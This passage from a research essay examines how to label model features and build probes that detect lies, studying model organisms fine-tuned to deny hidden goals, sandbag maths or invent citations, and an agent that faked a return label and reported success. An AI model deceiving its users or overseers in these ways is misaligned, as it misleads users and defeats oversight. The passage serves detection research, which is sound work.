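- Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to test individual claims.
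- The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

These checks cover only claims about the text. A reader can verify that three tests failed, but not that the model knew its report was false. The same patterns are assumed to hold for claims about what a model believes.

A label for lying may also depend on the sort of detail that NLAs get wrong. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one released NLA, using its reconstructor to measure how well an explanation fitted an activation. The correct explanation scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed a single claim in each explanation to describe something not in the conversation. The original scored higher than the altered version only 60.2% of the time across 35 comparisons, which is about 1.5 standard errors above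 chance (the standard error was 6.7 points).

"Three tests failed" and "no tests failed" also differ in a single claim. The experiment is small and assumes that the original explanations were true, though they may have contained errors. But the result fits the way NLAs learn, since training never requires the verbalizer to rule out a similar but false explanation. Šekrst and Geld make the related argument that good reconstruction shows an explanation is sufficient to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly.

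A stronger check is to change an explanation and see how the studied model's behaviour changes. Opus 4.6 normally ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, changed related words too, and ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation, and about half the time the model changed its rhyme to match. Someone could use the same method to change "tests failed" to "tests passed" in the explanation at the word "pass" and see whether the agent's later statements changed. Šekrst and Geld caution that a model might respond to such an edit as it would to new text in its prompt, so success wouldn't prove that the original state was a belief.

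Additional training can reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase that rewarded claims a judge could verify, which made explanations substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague instead. Claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward because the judge couldn't check them, so the training did not directly correct the claims that matter most for deception.

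### A verbalizer that starts from summaries

A plain copy of the studied model writes nonsense when an activation replaces a word in its prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training the verbalizer on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read a text up to some token and described the four or five features that a language model would most need in order to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write that description from the activation alone. After this first stage, the variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4.

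The researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces biases they have not studied carefully. One likely bias is towards what a reader would notice in the preceding text, such as its topic, format and probable next words. For "All tests pass", a typical summary would describe an agent finishing a task, which is also what an explainer with a 32-token window would write. The verbalizer may also have learned Claude's ideas about what a model ought to be thinking, and could mention deception just because a scene looks suspicious. About 95% of the training text resembled ordinary pretraining data, so it probably contained few examples of an assistant contradicting a tool.

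A related concern is text inversion, in which a model reconstructs the nearby text from an activation and then comments on it as any reader could, but this can't fully account for verbalizers' explanations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations included the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. All three versions of a model were given the same text, so that text can't have been the source of the three different words.

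It is less clear that reading activations is better than reading the text carefully. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, a book's period or an essayist's native language. It nearly always did better with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An NLA may therefore be less useful when the explainer is capable and has a long display window.

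*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by whether they help predict how changing a prompt affects behaviour. It counts a prediction as true if the change alters how often a behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it does so by at most 15 points. Bazzani and Mossing report that several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, did no better on this benchmark than a method that used only the transcript.

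### Asking an activation questions

An NLA explanation may leave out the property a researcher cares about. Activation oracles avoid this by answering questions about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer such questions, using a variety of tasks, and found that the ability carried over to quite different ones. In one test, the studied model had learned to give hints for the word "tree" without saying it. An oracle identified both the word and the goal from the model's activations.

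At the word "pass" in the matched pair, a researcher could ask whether the statement contradicts an earlier result. But the question suggests an answer, so a "yes" would be weaker evidence than an NLA mentioning the contradiction unprompted. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, small changes in wording raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. One oracle, when asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

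*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, since an oracle can look accurate by reconstructing the text and answering from it. It proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions. An oracle's "no" can also mislead, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that failed to detect particular concepts after fine-tuning. Anyone using an oracle to look for lies should first check that it can recognise known ones.

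### Labelling a feature from its direction

NLAs and oracles describe whole activations, which may each combine hundreds of active features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to label one feature at a time. They inserted each feature's direction into Llama 3.1 8B in place of a word and trained the model to write the feature's existing Neuronpedia label. They then tested it on 1,550 new features from the same model. The middle column gives a judge's rating, out of 100, of how closely each label matched the existing one. The last column gives the simulation score, multiplied by 100.

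| Source of the label | Match with existing label | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on its own features | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Llama's features | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Existing label | 100 | 43.3 |

The trained model did more than copy the nearest known label, and its labels predicted feature activity slightly better than the existing ones. Llama was also better than Qwen at explaining Llama's features. Li and colleagues think this is because Llama's activations resemble those it has to explain.

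*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 models in a similar way. The best version agreed with the existing label for 52% to 81% of new features, depending on the test set. Sometimes the new label was more precise. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the model labeled it "forever", the word on which the feature always activated most strongly.

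The explainer sees no text about the new feature in either method, but it is trained on labels that other explainers wrote from short passages. If those labels describe lie-tracking features as "claims that a task is complete", the trained explainer will learn to do the same, and a correct label would lower its measured agreement with those labels. Meng and colleagues also kept only training features whose example passages shared a coherent pattern, which could exclude long-range features whose passages seem unrelated.

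Better training labels would help, and the method may not need many. With 1,500 labels, agreement rose from at most 2.5% to between 36% and 74%. Researchers could try adding labels for long-range features they have confirmed with swap tests, although writing even a few hundred would take a lot of work.

### From one activation to a feature

An NLA explanation describes what a model represents at one token, but a feature's label has to describe what is present at all the tokens where the feature is active and absent where it isn't. At the word "pass", an explanation might mention the README, the end of the task and the test suite without indicating which of these the lie-tracking feature was responsible for.

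Comparing many explanations could solve this. A researcher could run the verbalizer at "pass" in 40 transcripts with a false claim and in their 40 honest twins, then ask an explainer what distinguishes the two sets. At 500 tokens each, the 80 explanations would total 40,000 tokens, compared with 240,000 for the full text of the 40 false transcripts alone. Random confabulations would probably cancel out, but biases from the verbalizer's initial training would not. The explainer would again also need the versions that end in "Three tests fail".

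Another approach is to verbalize the difference between two activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the activations of an original model from those of versions trained to conceal a word. Verbalizing the difference revealed the word for most of these versions. For a feature, one could subtract its contribution, fᵢ(x)·dᵢ, from the activation and see what disappears from the explanation. However, differences may be harder to explain than whole activations. Li and colleagues' model had a simulation score of 49.7 on whole activations but 32.0 on differences between them.

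No published study appears to have labeled a feature by combining NLA explanations across its uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA explanations generally agreed with the SAE features active at the same token, though the explanations were often more specific. This agreement makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that the labels would be better than those from text.

Long transcripts could also be a problem. Bazzani and Mossing limited contexts to 300 tokens when training their NLAs, and a verbalizer trained that way may not work well on an activation at token 6,000. As with SAEs, plotting reconstruction error against position would be a sensible first check.

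### Labels from weights and effects

Instead of asking when a feature is active, one can ask what it does. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix U, called the unembedding, to get a score for every possible next token. Applying the same matrix to a feature's direction gives

token scores = dᵢ·U

leaving out a normalisation step. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the feature pushes the model to write. This calculation requires no passages, so it makes no difference how long they are or whether the corpus contains any lies.

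Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested how often a feature can be explained clearly without the surrounding text. The top tokens for one feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, included "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". Liu and Deng counted a feature as clear if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in how the model represents them, and if a few tokens stood out from the rest. About a quarter of features passed in two Gemma 2 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspection.

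They also tested whether the predicted effects were real. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a clear feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparison feature did.

Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues proposed, tests a label against the text a model writes. The studied model writes one continuation normally and a second with the feature's strength changed. The label scores well if a scorer rates it as more likely given the second continuation than given the first. A label can therefore score well by describing the feature's effect, even if nobody can tell from the input why the feature was active.

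Labels of this kind are most useful for features with complex triggers and simple effects. Suppose a feature is active whenever a bracket that opened 2,000 tokens earlier is still open. The short passages shown to an explainer would have nothing in common, but the feature's direction might clearly raise the probability of a closing bracket. "Predicts a closing bracket" would then be a good label, but it would be hard to infer from 32 tokens of input.

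### Why lying may not have a simple effect

A lie-tracking feature has a complex trigger, and its effect may be complex too. It would be active on "I am a Liberal" in the Secret Agenda game and on "All tests pass" in the matched pair, but no obvious next word follows both lies. The feature might make the model add supporting detail in one case and change the subject in another. If it only represents a conflict between the model's claim and the record, it might hardly affect the next token.

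The effect could also come through attention. Liu and Deng found features that influence which positions the next layer attends to. Switching off features that direct attention from their own position changed that attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as switching off comparison features, depending on the model, layer and setting. A lie-tracking feature might direct attention back to the failed tests or to an earlier excuse. Its weights could show that it affects attention, but a label such as "directs attention in one head" wouldn't indicate that the feature is related to lying.

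A strong effect on the output can also be hard to interpret. In the Secret Agenda experiments, the "grammar" feature drew confessions. "Produces public apologies" would describe its effect at high strength, but a monitor still wouldn't know what the feature's activity means in an ordinary transcript.

Longer continuations might reveal effects that the next token doesn't. Suppose that after "All tests pass", a user asks the agent what the last test run reported. A researcher could compare the agent's answers with and without the lie-tracking feature switched off at the word "pass". If the answers changed, the feature would affect more than the wording of one sentence. But switching off the failure-memory feature might change them too, so the researcher would also need a swap test to interpret the result.

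## When text of any length does not show whether a statement is a lie

A reader who has all 6,000 tokens of the matched pair can see which "All tests pass" statement is false, because the failed tests are in the transcript. Many lies by agents can be identified from the transcript in this way. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and compared their reports with a record of every action and tool result. One agent couldn't read an attachment containing a return label, so it wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The record also shows what an agent could have known when it wrote a report, since the output of code run at turn t counts as known only from turn t + 1.

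There is no record of a model's own goals to check its statements against. If a model denies having a hidden goal, the complete transcript may contain nothing that confirms or contradicts the denial.

### One denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues studied denials of this kind in eight model organisms, all fine-tuned from Qwen3.6-27B. Seven came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), an earlier study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the seven invents academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety, and another quietly steers users away from anything that harms animals. Both deny their own behaviour when asked. If a user asks both models whether they make up citations and both say no, only the first is lying, and the difference between them is in their weights.

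The eighth organism promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers only. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise users' questions about GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and in none of 159 answers to free users. In one example, a user on each tier asked whether there was a company whose name it was supposed to work into infrastructure advice. It said no both times. Its private reasoning for the enterprise user mentioned the goal and the need to hide it, while its reasoning for the free user mentioned neither. The visible transcripts differ in one line of the system prompt, which names the user's tier, but a reader cannot tell from that line which tier comes with a hidden goal.

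### Training on lies that the transcript reveals

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a data set called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) to train their probes. Exactly half of its 163,016 transcripts end in a knowing falsehood. The labels depend on the transcript and common knowledge, so the same transcripts can train a probe for any model. A check with Claude Fable 5 suggested that about 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

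About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing data sets, with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?" In 39,250 transcripts, the answer to the follow-up is fixed text, such as "Yes, I was being straight with you," which is true only if the earlier answer was honest. These transcripts work like matched pairs, since a probe can't get the label from the final words and has to rely on what the activations carry forward from earlier text. That text is usually not far back, since the median transcript has 568 tokens, but the longest has about 190,000.

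The probes read activations from six layers, and only at the tokens of the last user message and the last reply. In the main hidden-goal tests, the researchers removed the organism's private reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The score is

score = p(Yes) − p(No)

where p is the probe's output with that reply filled in. After a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is a confession, so the score should be high. After an honest denial it should be low. The words the probe reads over are therefore the same for every denial, and an explainer given that stretch of text would have nothing to compare.

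The most capable type of probe separated one organism's false denials from another's true denials of the same goal with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. In the Bird Labs example, the score was 7.50 for the enterprise user and −14.34 for the free user.

Two organisms differ in other ways besides honesty, so a probe might separate them by model rather than by honesty. The subtraction makes this less likely because it removes any difference that is the same for "Yes" and "No". The two Bird Labs tiers are a better control because both use the same model, but they still aren't perfectly matched. For free users, the model's true denials of promoting Bird Labs scored somewhat higher than its other honest denials (AUROC 0.745), so a trace of the goal may remain when it is inactive.

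The next table compares each organism's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of the other organisms' goals. "Self-report" uses no probe and measures how strongly the organism favours "No" over "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully. The last column uses a threshold that allows at most 2% false alarms.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught |
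| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise users | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Gets maths wrong in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

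Bird Labs is the easiest case. In most of the others, the probe missed at least half the lies at this threshold. Self-report did about as well as the probe overall, with a median of 0.91 for both. So the relevant information also affects the model's next-word probabilities, and a labeller without a trained probe can get much of it by asking the model one question and comparing two probabilities.

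The maths organism was the hardest for both methods. In its reasoning, the model tends to write that it is "trained to underperform" rather than that it does underperform, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't fully believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation brings it up. When they put one of its own wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the wrong answer is also some evidence in the text that the denial is false. Their explanation also risks being circular, because if a detector's failure can count as evidence that the model had no belief to detect, it is hard to show that the detector is ever wrong.

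On simulated agent tasks, the same family of probes also detected hidden side tasks somewhat better than language models that read only the agents' actions.

### A probe is not a feature

The hidden-goal result shows that activations at a few tokens can contain evidence of a falsehood even when the words at those tokens contain none. Features are calculated from activations, so a feature could in principle distinguish the two denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test whether any existing SAE has such a feature.

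A probe learns from labelled examples which differences matter. An SAE is trained without labels, so it may leave out the direction that separates the two denials, or may spread it over many features, as with other lies.

The most capable probe is also much more complicated than a feature. It has about 7.6 million adjustable numbers and combines several layers and tokens, while a feature's strength is essentially one weighted sum at one token and layer. But the added complexity made little difference in the hidden-goal tests, where Hollinsworth and colleagues' simplest probes had a median AUROC of 0.90. Those probes take a weighted sum at a single token in each of six layers and average the results. This makes it more plausible that a single feature could be enough, though finding the right weights still required labels.

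The direct test would be to run an SAE for this model on both sets of denials and check whether any feature separates them. If one did, an explainer would still need information beyond the passages to name it. A natural language autoencoder could describe the activation instead, but someone would still have to verify its description of the model's beliefs.

### Why earlier probes did worse

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe Cooney and colleagues' probes as ineffective in the hidden-goal setting. In their earlier study, Cooney and colleagues had set out to fix a problem with the test models. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the statement, or learned to produce the words as a reflex. They looked at seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the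 beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

They then trained 13 organisms of seven types on two Qwen models, and kept only lies where the model's private reasoning showed the belief. That reasoning could have been a learned script, because training had included similar reasoning, so they also tested some of the beliefs indirectly. For example, when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, a model that secretly believed the user was a woman used the feminine form "allée". The gender models built on Qwen 3.6 showed the intended assumption in 78% of such tests, and those built on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. The maths organisms did better, reasoning about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

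Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did badly on these models. For the three that used activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read these models' private reasoning reached 0.82, but the selection of lies favoured it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the best earlier probe on the seven shared types. They left the private reasoning in the transcript for this comparison, and that reasoning often includes an explicit statement of the goal. The last column below averages their separate results with the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added. All figures are AUROCs, and those for the earlier probe are approximate.

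| Organisms | Earlier probe | FIBS probe, reasoning kept | FIBS probe, reasoning removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals, flattery, citations and self-promotion | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Assumed gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Maths | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

With the reasoning removed, the newer probe is ahead only on the first group, which is four of the seven organisms. The improvement on those four is still substantial, but it is less general than you would infer from the overall medians of 0.94 and 0.75.

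Several differences between the studies could explain the improvement. The earlier probe read one layer at one token and was trained on answers about which country a famous city is in, while the newer one read six layers and was trained on 28 families of transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS, which had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer. Architecture therefore seems to explain nearly half of the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The researchers haven't separated the effects of the training data, the questions and the base models.

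The choice of measure makes the two studies' results look more different than they are. Cooney and colleagues' headline figures are for balanced accuracy, with a threshold set on ordinary answers from another data set. Their best probe scored only 0.65 on this measure, despite an AUROC of 0.75. The newer probe caught a median of 40% of lies with at most 2% false alarms, which is a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69. Its threshold was set on each organism's own honest denials, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

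Both studies also select lies that the model's reasoning reveals. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is hard to avoid, because showing that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection. Neither study provides much evidence about a model that keeps its belief out of its reasoning. Some of the organisms reason as if they were quoting a system prompt that is no longer there, so their lies may resemble instructed lies more than those of a model that had developed a goal on its own.

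Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors might already be useful as one clue among many in an audit, but can't support a claim such as "this model does not have this goal" with 95% confidence. The newer results strengthen the case for using detectors as one clue, but don't show that they can support such claims with that much confidence.

### One signal or several

If models represented all lies in the same way, one well-chosen feature might detect them. The evidence for this is strongest when researchers instruct models to lie. *Rift* (2026) compared model families by describing each activation through its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which gave every model the same 48 coordinates. A probe trained on role-played lies in one family could detect lies from a bluffing game in another. A probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest statements perfectly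 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Controls for reply length gave mixed results across families.

But the models in these experiments had been told to deceive, so the shared signal might represent the instruction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated deceptive replies written under an added instruction from those written without one. Its detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed deception, but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. The spontaneous scores are less precise because there were far fewer cases (122 of 2,928 deceptive replies for the larger model), but the gap is too large to dismiss. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also distinguishes the two, and reports that what detects deception can differ from what controls it.

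In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that deception has several forms that need separate probes. They trained each probe by giving Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements under an honest and a deceptive system prompt. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The standard prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten data sets, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best prompts for each data set, from a list based on types of deception, gave 0.797.

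Part of that last gain comes from choosing the winner after seeing the test results, which would raise the average even if the differences were noise. The researchers' experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching also helps when the type of deception is known in advance. But needing different training prompts doesn't prove that the model has different internal signals. A probe trained on a broader mix of lies might cover them all, and FIBS was an attempt at this.

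A more direct test holds the words fixed. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined cases in which a model says "I do not know the answer" to a hazardous question. Sometimes it does know, and sometimes it doesn't. They compared two kinds of direction:

- A persona direction is the average activation while the model plays deceptive characters, minus the average while it plays honest ones.
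- The knowledge direction is the average activation after questions the model can answer, minus the average after questions nobody can answer. The researchers put the same denials of knowledge after both sets of questions, so the wording can't create the difference.

Persona directions transferred fairly well between different kinds of lie on three of four models. But when true and false denials had the same wording, the persona directions mostly did not beat the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded. The table gives AUROCs for these denials, with that score in the second column.

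| Model | Random directions | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction did better on three models, though only narrowly on Qwen. The Gemma test had just 34 lies. The true and false denials also answered different questions, which could explain some of the difference. On models fine-tuned to hide that they know the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored above the random threshold on Llama (0.861 against 0.824) but well below it on Mistral (0.440 against 0.765).

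These results suggest that "deception" covers at least a deceptive manner, an instruction to deceive, and knowledge of the answer that is being denied. A lie may involve all of these or only one, and researchers could easily label a feature "lying" when it tracks only one of them if their test doesn't separate them.

Searching a dictionary of features can also turn up high scores by chance. If features behaved like random directions, about 800 of 32,768 would score above 0.733 on the Llama denials. Real features differ in that most are inactive on any given text, but an AUROC of 0.75 from a search that large would be weak evidence unless the feature also scored well on new denials.

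### What a labeller has to add

Suppose a feature is active on the Bird Labs model's denials to enterprise users and inactive on its denials to free users. An explainer that sees only the passages would probably label it "denials of hidden instructions". That label is too broad because it also describes the denials to free users. A better label requires evidence about what the model believed, and there are three practical ways to get it.

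One way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions and kept those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switched without mentioning the hint, they counted its new answer as contradicting its belief. This inference isn't always right, because a hint that looks like an answer key might change the model's mind.

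The Bird Labs model has a built-in pressure to deny its goal, but its training also included a password meant to make it reveal it. The model revealed the goal in 99 of 100 enterprise conversations with the password, and in 1 of 100 free ones. These results would support the label "denials of a goal that the model admits when given its password". Most models have no such password, and a model that denies its goal under every condition would wrongly pass as honest.

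Knowledge of the model's training is another source of evidence. Training records would show that the model learned to promote Bird Labs to enterprise users and hide it, which would support "false denials of promoting Bird Labs". The records have to specify which users, because a labeller who knew only that the model promoted Bird Labs would count its denials to free-tier users as lies too. Whether that is wrong depends partly on the definition of lying. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know it is lying in the context where it lies, but note that some earlier studies accept a belief held in any context. Training can also fail to produce the intended belief. Cooney and colleagues found that an earlier model organism, trained to believe that the user was a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

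The remaining option is to compare two model organisms, A and B, made from the same base model but with different hidden goals, by asking each about both goals. The table gives invented strengths for four features, with an honest confession in the last column.

| Feature | A denies A's goal (lie) | B denies A's goal (true) | A denies B's goal (true) | B denies B's goal (lie) | A admits A's goal (true) |
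| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Model A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Own-goal | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Lie-tracking | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Comparing A and B on A's goal alone, as in the first two columns, would rule out the denial feature but not the feature that merely recognises model A. A measure like the one for the matched pair uses all four denials:

I = [f(A, A's goal) − f(B, A's goal)] − [f(A, B's goal) − f(B, B's goal)]

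The value of I is 0 for the denial and model-A features, 8 for the own-goal feature and 12 for the lie-tracking feature. The confession separates the last two because the model tells the truth about its goal there, which leaves the own-goal feature active but not the lie-tracking feature. Only the lie-tracking feature would support the label "denials of a goal the model has". The same SAE has to work on both organisms, so its reconstruction error on each needs checking first.

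Whether a lie can be identified from the text can also depend on the explainer. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, such as questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Their probes, trained only on FIBS, separated clearly false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. A judge from another developer could identify false answers from the text, but a model with the same censorship might not. For a feature active on such answers, a labeller should therefore use an explainer that doesn't share the studied model's training.
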